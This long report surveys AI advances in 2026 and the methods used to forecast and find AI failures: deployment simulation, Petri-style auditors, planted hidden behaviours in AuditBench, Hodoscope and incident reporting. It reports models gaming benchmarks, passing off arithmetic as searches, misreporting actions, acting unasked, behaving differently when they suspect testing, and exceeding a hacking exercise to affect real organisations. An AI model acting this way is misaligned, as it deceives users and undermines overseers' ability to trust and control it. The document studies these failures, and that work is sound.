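AI's advances in mathematics in 2026 were just as startling, but people had been asking about them for years. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven Millennium Prize Problems, and before 2026 mathematicians had solved only one. Smithsonian Magazine reported that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to another, about the Navier–Stokes equations for the movement of fluids. A group of AI agents had found a vortex for which the equations break down.

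On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given a model about 4,000 problems, and that 63% of the 372 results were full solutions and another 27% covered special cases. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, who had worked with unreleased Claude models, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) notes that a few years earlier, people had mocked AI models because they couldn't reliably multiply.

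The earliest relevant forecasting question with a known date, isinlor's (2020) *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, opened on Metaculus on 14 August 2020. Another Metaculus question, clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, had a deadline of July 2025. By that month, Manifold had at least two open markets, *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* and *Will an AI solve any important mathematical conjecture before January 1st, 2030?* By spring 2026, Manifold also had *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, whose list includes the Riemann hypothesis.

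These were some of the forecasts before the autumn of 2026:

| Event | Forecast | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium problem before July 2025 | 1% | Late 2024 |
| AI solves a Millennium problem before 2030 | 31% | July 2025 |
| AI solves an important conjecture before 2030 | 71% | July 2025 |
| The next Millennium problem to be solved falls to AI | 38% | Late 2025 |
| Somebody proves the Riemann hypothesis | Median date of December 2059 | Late 2025 |
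| AI solves one of 129 listed conjectures before 2027 | 29% | Spring 2026 |

The forecasters' list included all of these events, so any fault lies mostly in the answers. Some of the answers were reasonable, since the 1% forecast was for an event that didn't happen and the forecasts near 30% aren't clear mistakes. In a smaller market, Manifold's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, the probability for 2025 to 2029 was at one point 55%, so some traders expected a solution soon.

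The Riemann forecast looks much worse. If forecasters had spread the probability evenly over time, a median date 34 years away would imply a chance of about 2% in the first year. The proof came within about a year. A rival forecaster who had said 20% would have given that outcome about ten times the probability. However, only 21 people had contributed to the question, and they may not represent the site as a whole.

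Forecasts of when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved moved earlier during 2026 but were still years too late. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Metaculus forecasters expected a proof in the 2040s as recently as July and in about 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz warns that many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier. OpenAI's October release included a hint, a result on a weaker version of the hypothesis, but *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) still calls the full proof six weeks later "a huge surprise".

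These forecasts all depended on how quickly AI was improving at mathematics. Anyone who misjudged that would have been wrong about several at once, so the forecasts don't amount to half a dozen separate mistakes.

### What the mathematics questions would have missed

Some questions were worded in ways that might exclude the results they were about. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (opened 1 October 2024) requires an AI to solve a Millennium problem on its own and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the solution. Alpöge's collaboration with Claude would probably fail the first condition. A proof by AI agents might meet it, but peer review could still take years. The median forecast of December 2035 therefore partly reflects how long journals take.

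The Manifold market on 129 conjectures allows human help only if the AI did more than 90% of the work. Alpöge describes guiding the work to the right starting point, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Whoever resolves the market would have to estimate from that account what percentage of the work Claude did.

The market on important conjectures requires the AI's main insight to fit into 5,000 words and 2,000 mathematical symbols. The summary must also be good enough that a specialist a few years earlier could probably have used it to complete the proof within a year. According to Häggström, the AI's explanation of the Riemann proof runs to more than 250,000 pages. A long proof can still rest on a short idea, but the rule seems to be written for an AI that contributes one brilliant step and leaves the rest to people.

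Because of these details, a trader could correctly predict the biggest mathematical event of 2026 and still lose. The questions still have some use, since hundreds of other results came out that year and some may satisfy the rules.

OpenAI's October release is a better candidate for an advance that no question covered. The questions above are about whether AI would solve at least one problem from a list, or when it would solve a particular one, not how many open problems it would solve in a year or what share of a large batch. The 372 results came from about 9% of the problems OpenAI gave its model, and only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which suggests a fairly general ability. A question about a single famous problem can't distinguish such an ability from one lucky success. This gap is provisional, because a fuller search of Metaculus, Manifold or the real-money exchanges might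 turn up an earlier question about the number of results.

### A valuable question that looked worthless

The Riemann proof also shows how low a question's value of information can be before a surprising answer arrives. Mowshowitz quotes a report that the odds in real-money markets of someone settling P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to above 50% within about a week of the proof. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, is the question of whether every puzzle whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve. A move from 5% to 50% scores about 1.2 bits on CruxBench's scale for price movements, about nine times the average for the best moments its researchers could pick with hindsight.

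Almost nobody would have chosen the Riemann proof as a crux beforehand. A Claude model estimated the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05% and described anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. At 0.05%, a question about the proof would have had a VOI of about 0.0006 bits for P versus NP, even if everyone had known how the market would react, and would have ranked far below the rare warning sign in the earlier table. Mowshowitz considers the new price an overreaction, so the proof may have been less informative than the market's response suggests. But even if the market had moved much less, the effect of the answer would have been far larger than the expected value of the question.

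According to Mowshowitz, the biggest mistake in Claude's forecast was not treating the question itself as evidence. People rarely ask whether a proof will appear within 40 days unless they have heard something. A question writer's reasons for asking can be informative, though forecasters usually treat the question as a neutral request for a probability.

### Cryptography: a discovery that outsiders couldn't see

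The cryptography case is harder to classify. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which the US government wants everyone to adopt quickly. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

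From the testers' point of view, this wasn't a coverage gap. The companies say they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, and those tests revealed the problem. The danger was also public knowledge by the summer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, describes two attacks that its researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

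After July, therefore, anyone could have written a forecasting question about whether AI would find a weakness in cryptography that people rely on. Finding out whether anyone did would require searching the platforms' archives. Without that search, the question can't be called unasked, and no earlier forecast is available to score as right or wrong.

Such a question would also have been difficult to resolve. The companies found the weaknesses "in recent months" but have withheld their methods and the exact dates. A question with a deadline at the end of October would have resolved No for lack of public evidence, and readers of the December statement couldn't tell whether that was correct. The secrecy may well be justified, since details could help attackers, but forecasters can get credit for predicting No when the event had already happened.

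Cryptographers publish a system and invite people to break it, rather than trying to list every possible attack. They trust the system more as attempts fail. This method can reveal attacks the designers never imagined, but only if one of the attackers is able to find them. The old mathematics passed this test while attackers lacked the help of the latest AI models.

### How much can known surprises tell us?

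In most of these cases, someone had described the danger or advance beforehand. But known surprises are a biased sample, because they include a failure only if someone noticed it, recognised it as a failure and made it public. They are therefore weak evidence that most coverage gaps come from neglect rather than a lack of imagination.

Suppose that AI systems have 100 untested failure modes, of which 20 are conspicuous and 80 are subtle. If people notice 90% of the conspicuous ones and 10% of the subtle ones, they will know of 26, of which 18 (69%) are conspicuous, compared with 20% of the full set. GPT-4o's flattery was very conspicuous because the model had hundreds of millions of users and people wanted to share quotations from it. Georgetown Law reports experts' warnings that later models may flatter people more skilfully, which would be harder to detect.

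The sample probably also understates how common unimagined failures are, because they are harder to recognise when they happen. Sycophancy already had a name and a research literature, so users and journalists could say what was wrong within days. Without a name, the same conversations might have looked like unrelated oddities for much longer.

What is publicly known about AI failures also depends on what companies disclose. Much of the detail about the sycophancy case is public because OpenAI chose to publish it. Including other cases could also have changed the mix. One example is calculator hacking, in which an OpenAI model used its web browser to do arithmetic and presented this to users as a search.

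Hindsight is a separate problem, because people have published thousands of worries about AI, and after a failure someone can usually find one that resembles it. A vague resemblance shouldn't count as a prediction. A fairer test would start with a fixed list of concerns, such as the one Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2023, and have people who didn't write it decide which later failures it covers. Forecasts with dates attached and the survey on emergent misalignment are useful for the same reason, because they record what people expected before they knew the answer.

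The expert testers' unease about GPT-4o also looks more significant now than it could have at the time. OpenAI says it should have paid closer attention, and the model that felt slightly off did turn out to be dangerous. But OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it hasn't said how often testers felt the same way about versions that caused no trouble. OpenAI ignored a very good warning if testers were uneasy only about this update, but the warning carried no information if they were uneasy about every update.

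Even a complete list of surprises would not show what share of serious failures the tests missed. Most people would think release tests were working well if they missed five serious failures in a year but caught 1,000, and very poorly if they missed five and caught only two. Developers don't publish full counts of what their tests catch, and nobody can count the failures that are still hidden. Forecasting platforms similarly publish the questions they accept but not a full list of the ideas they reject, so nobody can check how many of the rejected events later happened.

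## Can testers find unlisted failures before release?

Testers have occasionally found failures that nobody had listed, but there is little evidence that they can do so reliably. Their two main methods are to rerun real users' conversations on an unreleased model and check its replies for anything wrong, and to have an AI agent improvise conversations with the model. Both can produce situations that the writers of a fixed test suite would never have chosen. A person or a machine must still recognise the failure, and researchers disagree about whether machines can recognise a kind of harm they weren't told to look for.

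### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI announced its replay method, deployment simulation, in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
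3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the list.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, then freeze it, along with the instructions for the AI graders. Count how often each kind of misbehaviour appears in the replies, and use those rates as forecasts.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model. Compare the rates, and check whether the list missed anything important.

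For example, if 20 replies in 100,000 misreport what a tool did, the forecast is that the released model will do this at the same rate. Each rate therefore works like a forecasting question, with the frozen grader as its resolution criteria.

Simulating deployment improves coverage mainly because users chose the subjects of the conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) argues that testers can then increase coverage by simulating more conversations, without having to think of more tests.

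Williams and colleagues tried the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases in the GPT-5 series. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, of which eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment and extremism, and nine concerned the model's own conduct, such as making up facts. The sample represents much of ordinary ChatGPT use, but it leaves out business accounts, software that calls the models directly, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

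### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI already had a test based on "challenging prompts", which are real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared this test with deployment simulation on nine kinds of harmful content, asking whether each would become more or less common with the next release. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and challenging prompts in seven (54%).

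The gap depends partly on extremism, which accounted for three of the six misses for challenging prompts. That test recorded no extremism failures for any model, so it couldn't predict a change. Without extremism, deployment simulation got nine out of ten right and challenging prompts got seven. For the 14 smaller changes, deployment simulation got eight right and challenging prompts got nine.

A much simpler method, which assumes that each rate will stay the same as it was for the previous model, was harder to beat. The researchers had predicted that deployment simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates more accurately than this method, but the results didn't support that prediction (p = 0.66). The simulation came closer for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It did better for eight of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the nine whose rates were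 steadier. Its better results where rates changed still make it useful, because a method that always predicts no change can't warn of one.

OpenAI registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts, so they test accuracy fairly but don't fully demonstrate forecasting before release. The researchers also corrected two errors after seeing the outcomes, and both corrections made their method look worse.

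### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses a web browser for arithmetic and passes it off as a search. This is a form of reward hacking, which means meeting a task's literal requirements without serving its purpose. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT conversations they studied.

OpenAI reports that its audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment would have found calculator hacking. The test was retrospective, since users already had the model. OpenAI describes the result in one passage as detection before release, but the evidence supports only the weaker claim that the audit would have found the behaviour. This is also the only positive case, and probably an easy one, because calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was more common than any other misaligned behaviour in the study.

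The simulation did much worse at predicting how often GPT-5.4 would do the same thing. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change from the previous model would have given 11.0, about a third of the real rate. Williams and colleagues mainly blame differences between the simulation and the real service, including separate software for generating replies, which they have since fixed.

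An error like this affects discovery as well as forecasting. An auditor would have about 35 chances to notice calculator hacking in 100,000 real replies, but only about two in the same number of simulated replies. If the behaviour had been new in GPT-5.4, the audit could easily have missed it.

### A forecast about failures nobody had named

Williams and colleagues also registered a prediction that no unlisted kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in at least about one in 35,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 (0.003%). After the release, they audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no unlisted kind.

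They chose the threshold so that finding nothing would be informative. A behaviour at the threshold rate should appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with about a 1 in 200 chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They assumed that at most ten new kinds existed, so the chance that any kind at or above the threshold would appear fewer than ten times is at most 5%. They also assumed that the audit would notice every kind that appeared ten times or more.

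The result depends heavily on that last assumption. If the audit had only an even chance of recognising a particular new behaviour, it would find nothing half the time even when the behaviour was there. Calculator hacking is the only direct evidence of what the audit can recognise. The prediction would also be counted as correct if the behaviour occurred but nobody noticed it, as can happen with a forecasting question about hidden events.

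### Agents that improvise the tests

A replay can only use situations that users have already created, so testers also have AI models invent new ones. In an early version of this, Perez and colleagues had models write a collection of questions in 2022, and newer systems hold whole conversations.

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses AI to test other models. A researcher writes a "seed instruction", a plain description of a situation or behaviour to explore. An AI auditor then plays the user, invents the setting and makes up the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. It can also rewind the conversation and try something else. An AI judge scores each transcript on qualities such as deception and sycophancy, and people read the most worrying transcripts.

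In its first trial, Petri tested 14 models with 111 seeds. Some seeds had the model do routine office work for an invented company whose files contained evidence of wrongdoing. Several models tried to report the company without being asked, a behaviour Anthropic had already seen in an earlier model. Some did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Petri had helped reveal an odd variant of a known behaviour, in a situation that people had designed to provoke it.

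Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number of seeds to 181, adding subjects such as collusion between agents. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results at that point, while Grok 4 stood out for acting without being asked and then misreporting what it had done. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools. Petri's third version has an add-on that runs the tested model inside the software it would use in real deployments.

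Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It also runs its own larger audit, which has 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, according to the third-party summary *Automated Behavioral Audit*. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was a "slight regression" on this audit's overall measure of misaligned behaviour.

The results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, are harder to interpret. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to check whether it thought it was being tested. In 43% of the audit transcripts, that belief appeared to affect something the model chose to do, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic says little about whether the belief made the model behave better or worse,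 or by how much.

### Where the list comes back

Improvised tests still depend on lists that people write. Anthropic advises seed writers to brainstorm widely, using real incidents, other safety research and conversations with colleagues. These are good sources, but in them people mostly find concerns that somebody already has. A seed about collusion may lead the auditor to an unexpected form of collusion, but probably not to an unrelated failure.

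Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* writes seeds automatically. Given a description such as "the model validates a user's fantastical beliefs", it produces a set of scenarios and a 1-to-10 scale for judging the results. This saves a lot of work, but a person must still name the behaviour or choose one from a menu of more than 20. The extra scenarios therefore test the chosen failure mode more thoroughly but do not add new failure modes.

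The judge's scoring criteria are another list, which in Petri has more than 35 built-in qualities. People read only a small share of the transcripts, so if a model does something harmful that none of the qualities describes, its transcript may score low and go unread. Petri reduces this risk by also scoring how concerning and how bizarre each conversation is overall, but these scores help only if the AI judge detects that something is wrong.

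Anthropic warns that Petri's scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because the absolute values depend on how many seeds could provoke each behaviour, and that number is "largely arbitrary". If researchers doubled the share of seeds about flattery, an unchanged model would get a higher average score for sycophancy. Deployment simulation instead gets its mix of situations from users, so its rates can serve as forecasts.

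### How often auditors find planted failures

Researchers can measure an auditor's sensitivity by giving a model a bad habit and seeing whether the auditor finds it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this with 14 habits, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. They trained each habit into a model in four ways, making 56 models, and also trained the models not to admit to the habit. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses at its habit, and succeeded if any was right.

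| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation plus the 50 most suspicious Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Conversation plus a tool that has another AI write varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The Petri transcripts helped the investigator identify some habits but made others harder to identify. It identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts with the transcripts, up from 17 without them, but a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute this to Petri's standard seeds, which at the time focused on a fairly narrow set of scenarios, mostly opportunities for serious sabotage.

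Current auditors might do better than these success rates suggest. The study used the first version of Petri, and its investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones would probably beat. But the test was also easier than testing a new release, because the investigator knew that each model had a planted habit, while a real tester doesn't know whether there is anything to find. The investigator also had ten guesses, so a successful run could include nine wrong ones, which a real tester would have to investigate.

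### Looking for differences instead of named failures

Testers can also search for failures without naming them first. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, assume that bad behaviour is often distinctive, so they look for anything that one group of AI agents does much more than another. Their software splits each agent's work into single actions, has an AI summarise them, and places similar actions close together on a map. It highlights the areas where one group is over-represented, and a person looks at a few examples from those areas to decide whether anything is wrong.

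This method was tested on Commit0, a benchmark in which agents must rewrite code that its designers have removed from a program. The map showed that one model, MiniMax-M2.5, spent an unusual amount of time looking through the program's history. The original code was still there, and the model was copying it. After the benchmark's maintainers fixed the flaw, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

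Nobody had known about the flaw in Commit0, and a person using this method found it in less than ten minutes. But researchers already knew that agents had cheated in the same way on another benchmark, so this was a new case of a known failure. The method also depends on differences between groups of agents, because no area of the map would have stood out if they had all copied the code equally often.

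Zhong and colleagues left the final decision to people because AI judges can miss unfamiliar misbehaviour. When they showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent retrieving an answer from a program's history, the model called this "a routine investigation step". It recognised the cheating only after they gave it a report describing the problem.

### Gaikwad's argument

That failure is close to the one at the centre of Gaikwad's *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), published in September. Several studies had found that automated attackers beat human red-teamers on standard benchmarks, and some readers concluded that testers no longer needed people. Gaikwad, an independent researcher, accepts the results but rejects the conclusion, in three steps:

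1. A benchmark's list of harms reflects the people who wrote it. At present, that mostly means English, American and British law, and Western institutions.
2. A test built from such a list rarely reveals harms outside it.
3. Automated search tries more and more ways of producing the listed harms. However hard it searches, it won't conclude that the list is missing an entry, because noticing this usually takes familiarity with a place where the missing harm occurs.

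Gaikwad therefore wants evaluators whose circumstances differ from the developers', and proposes separate scores for how efficiently a method searches a given list and how quickly it adds new kinds of harm to that list.

The argument relies partly on the history of cryptography. Until the early 1990s, academic cryptographers judged a system mainly by its mathematics. Then the security researcher Ross Anderson studied fraud at cash machines and found that criminals exploited faulty equipment, careless installation and human procedures, and almost never broke the mathematics. Later researchers recovered secret keys by timing a device's calculations or by provoking hardware errors. Gaikwad notes that decades of improvements in automated code-breaking had produced neither kind of attack.

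The medical examples involve tests on too narrow a group of people. From 1977 to 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could have children out of most early drug trials, so most of the data on doses and side effects in that period came from men. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

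Cryptography supports the argument better than medicine does. The exclusion of women was an official policy, and researchers had documented the oximeter problem by 2005. In both medical cases, people knew about the gap, or could have known, and didn't act on it. These cases are strong evidence that institutions need outside pressure, but weaker evidence that a machine couldn't have spotted the omission, since a count of trial participants by sex would have shown the exclusion of women.

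### The multilingual test

Gaikwad also ran a small experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The experiment used 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Another AI model labelled none of the 75 English replies unsafe, compared with 35 of the 375 replies in other languages (9.3%). The number of unsafe replies ranged from five in Tagalog to eight each in Swahili and Bengali.

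Gaikwad calculates that a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 770 tries (p = 0.0013). That calculation treats the 375 requests as independent, but they are 75 requests, each translated into five languages. The result also holds for each language alone. The evidence is weakest in Tagalog, where five requests got an unsafe reply in translation and a safe one in English, and none went the other way. If language made no difference, the chance of all five going that way would be 1 in 32.

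The labels are a bigger problem because an AI assigned them, and no Yoruba speaker, for example, checked the replies it labelled unsafe in that language. If the labelling model makes more mistakes outside English, some of the measured difference may come from those mistakes. Gaikwad acknowledges this and presents the experiment only as proof that such gaps can exist.

Even if every label is right, the experiment tests the second step of the argument much more than the third. All 75 requests came from the existing list of harms, so the gap was in the languages covered rather than the kinds of harm. Once a person had chosen the languages, software translated and labelled everything in about two hours on an ordinary computer. The results show that English tests miss failures in other languages, but they leave open whether automated search can find them.

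### Does calculator hacking refute the argument?

If OpenAI's retrospective test is reliable, calculator hacking is a counterexample to the broad claim that automated search can't notice a missing category. But Gaikwad's argument is mainly about searches that start from a list of harms, while deployment simulation starts from users' conversations, which supplied variety that a list would have left out.

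The behaviour still had to be recognised during the audit, which was probably not very hard. A model that pretends to have searched is misleading its user, and dishonesty was already a familiar concern. OpenAI's list of 20 includes lying about tools, which is closely related. A model repeating a local euphemism for ethnic violence would be harder to notice. Replaying conversations might produce that reply, but a reader who doesn't know the phrase would see nothing wrong.

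Other research also suggests that AI models can add entries to a list when people give them a broad idea of what to look for. For *TraceDance* (2026), models read records of real work by AI agents, picked out behaviour that seemed undesirable and grouped it. People then chose 28 recurring kinds, such as claiming that software had passed tests the agent never ran. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a model sorts the unintended actions of computer-using agents into its own categories, but researchers define for it what counts as unintended.

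Neither side has run the experiment that would settle the question. An automated attacker would start from an English-centred list, people who live in other settings would search the same model, and researchers would compare how many harms specific to those settings each found. If the attacker did as well as the people, the third step of the argument would be wrong. Gaikwad lists this as one of three results that would count against the argument. For now, OpenAI has one retrospective case of a machine finding a new kind of dishonesty, and Gaikwad has evidence that English-language tests miss failures elsewhere.

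### What outside evaluators add

Outside evaluators have found problems they weren't looking for. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

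Outsiders can also help just by asking for evidence. In July 2026, Anthropic had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts for cases where its models had gained access to other organisations' systems during tests. The agent found three, but the search had overlooked another set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for the nonprofit tester METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that these contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

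Outside testers don't necessarily bring a new perspective, however. Like developers, evaluators with a fixed assignment work from a list. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the agreement covered the model's ability to do AI research, and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary. Both METR and the UK institute also employ specialists who share much of the developers' background, whereas Gaikwad wants people from the places that developers know least.

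One way to reach such people is to let anyone contribute. Anthropic invites the public to submit new seeds for Petri, and Yu and colleagues recommend websites where people can report failures and get credit when a benchmark adopts them. This makes it easier to add to the list, but contributors still need to hear about the project and have time to take part.

### What each method can reach

The methods miss different failures, so a developer would learn more from combining them than from expanding any one. The table roughly compares them based on how each works and the evidence so far.

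| Method | Ordinary use | Rare events | New abilities | Unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test suite | Only what its writers chose | Good for events someone has named | Poor until someone writes new tests | Usually poor |
| Deployment simulation | Good | Poor | Poor | Only those already in the conversations |
| Improvising auditor | Fair, if the scenarios are realistic | Good for events a seed sets up | Fair | Depends on the seeds |
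| Outside evaluators | Limited by small samples | Good for events they think of | Fair, if they get early access | Good, if they know the setting |

For ordinary use, deployment simulation has a clear advantage because models can hardly distinguish it from real use. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with close to 100% of traditional tests. The simulation's main weakness here is that the new model writes only one reply. The older model wrote the earlier ones, so the simulation can't show how the new model would affect the course of a long conversation. This might explain why OpenAI forecast only 10.6 cases of encouraging emotional dependence per 100,000 replies, about a third of the real rate of 32.1, though other errors could also have caused the gap.

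Simulated conversations are unlikely to reveal very rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. On a service with 500 million weekly users, it would happen about 50 times a week if each user had one conversation. An improvising auditor can set up a rare situation directly, such as a chance to sabotage a safety test, but only if someone has thought of that situation.

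New abilities cause a different problem, because people adapt their requests to what a model can do. Few users ask for a week-long project if the current model can manage only an hour's work, so replayed conversations would contain few such requests. OpenAI has made some progress with agents by replaying 120,000 of its employees' coding-agent sessions, using another AI to imitate the tools. When that AI had access to the original session, a copy of the code and records of earlier tool results, an AI judge could no longer tell the imitated tools from real ones. But the employees had still chosen tasks that suited the older model. An auditor such as Petri can invent tools and tasks that don't exist yet, but it is limited to what its underlying model can generate.

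Even a very large replay can contain few conversations from unfamiliar settings. If a language accounts for one conversation in 1,000, a replay of 200,000 would include about 200 in that language, and a failure that affected 1% of them would appear about twice. Outside researchers can also run replays, using public collections such as WildChat. Williams and colleagues' forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat's older conversations, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. That is accurate enough to be useful, so researchers could deliberately sample more conversations in a neglected language and have its speakers read the replies.

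## What does real use reveal that testing missed?

Real use reveals many failures that testing missed, but mostly those that upset or injure somebody who can complain. Developers can search for such failures in their users' conversations, and anyone can read about them in public databases of AI incidents. Neither source depends on a tester having thought of the failure. But both reveal failures only after a model has begun to cause trouble, and they tend to miss failures that affect people who liked what the model did or never knew AI was involved.

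### Searching for conversations that go badly

In January 2026, OpenAI described a way to find unknown misbehaviour through users' reactions. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, sets out three steps:

1. AI judges read past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allow it, and look for ones in which the user's mood gets worse.
2. For each of these, a judge considers whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that might explain the change, and quotes the evidence.
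3. AI models group the diagnoses to find common themes.

Nobody tells the judges which failures to expect. In one case they found, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro (a small program) to delete certain data, but didn't make clear whether to delete a few cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking first or making a backup. The user ran the code and lost all their data. In another case, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background and gave delivery times, although it couldn't work in the background. The user waited for hours before ChatGPT said it couldn't. A test made of single messages would miss the second failure, because only the later messages show that the promise was false.

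Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. They are a good place to start looking for violations, but most could still be elsewhere. If the mood worsens in 5% of conversations, for example, those conversations would contain only about 10% of all violations.

More capable judges did better. OpenAI tested them on a mixture of real conversations and red-teaming that contained more bad behaviour than usual, and compared their severity scores with those of human experts. GPT-5 came closer to the experts than the older o3, and o3 came closer than o1. The three models ranked in the same order at detecting real problems without raising false alarms. Sheahan concludes that o1, then about a year old, wasn't good enough for this work.

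There is less evidence that the judges can find a new kind of failure. They correctly identified known differences between models, such as GPT-5's cooler tone compared with GPT-4o, which people had already complained about. Most of the published examples break an existing rule about honesty or uncertainty. The closest example to a failure not covered by those rules is a minor one, in which ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row by asking permission to continue instead of taking the obvious next step.

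### Adverse event reporting

Only OpenAI can search ChatGPT's conversations this way. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes a public reporting system for the United States, modelled on the adverse event reports that regulators collect in medicine and aviation.

In medicine, reports of bad reactions can reveal dangers that nobody specified in advance. RADAR, a partnership between academics and regulators, investigated individual cases and found harmful reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that clinical trials had missed. The US reporting system grew out of disasters. More than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a drug sold without any safety testing. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before sale, and in 1962 it made companies report bad reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Doctors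 and patients can also report them voluntarily.

Aviation puts more emphasis on protecting the person who reports. NASA runs a voluntary reporting system with the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, and releases only anonymised reports. A pilot who admits a mistake gets some protection from lawsuits and from penalties such as losing a flying certificate. Without that protection, the people who know most about a mistake would have good reason to keep quiet.

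For AI, Gailmard and colleagues recommend two tiers of reporting. The main developers would have to report a short list of severe events, such as security breaches, safety-critical failures and malicious behaviour by a model. Users and companies that build products on the models could report less serious harms voluntarily. Reports would go to existing agencies where possible, such as the FDA for a failure in a medical device, and a central AI office could help coordinate.

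### Separating a signal from noise

The list is short partly because an agency that asks for everything may get too many trivial reports to notice the serious ones. The FDA also sorts reports by how severe the event was, whether anyone had seen that reaction before, and whether the product caused it. A severe reaction that nobody has seen before deserves attention even if there is only one report.

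With more reports, analysts can look for unusual proportions. If 4% of the reports about one AI model mention deleted files, compared with 1% for other models, analysts have a good reason to read those reports. The difference doesn't prove that the model is at fault, because one widely shared story could prompt many similar reports. Researchers who monitor vaccines repeat such checks as data arrive, which helps them detect problems sooner.

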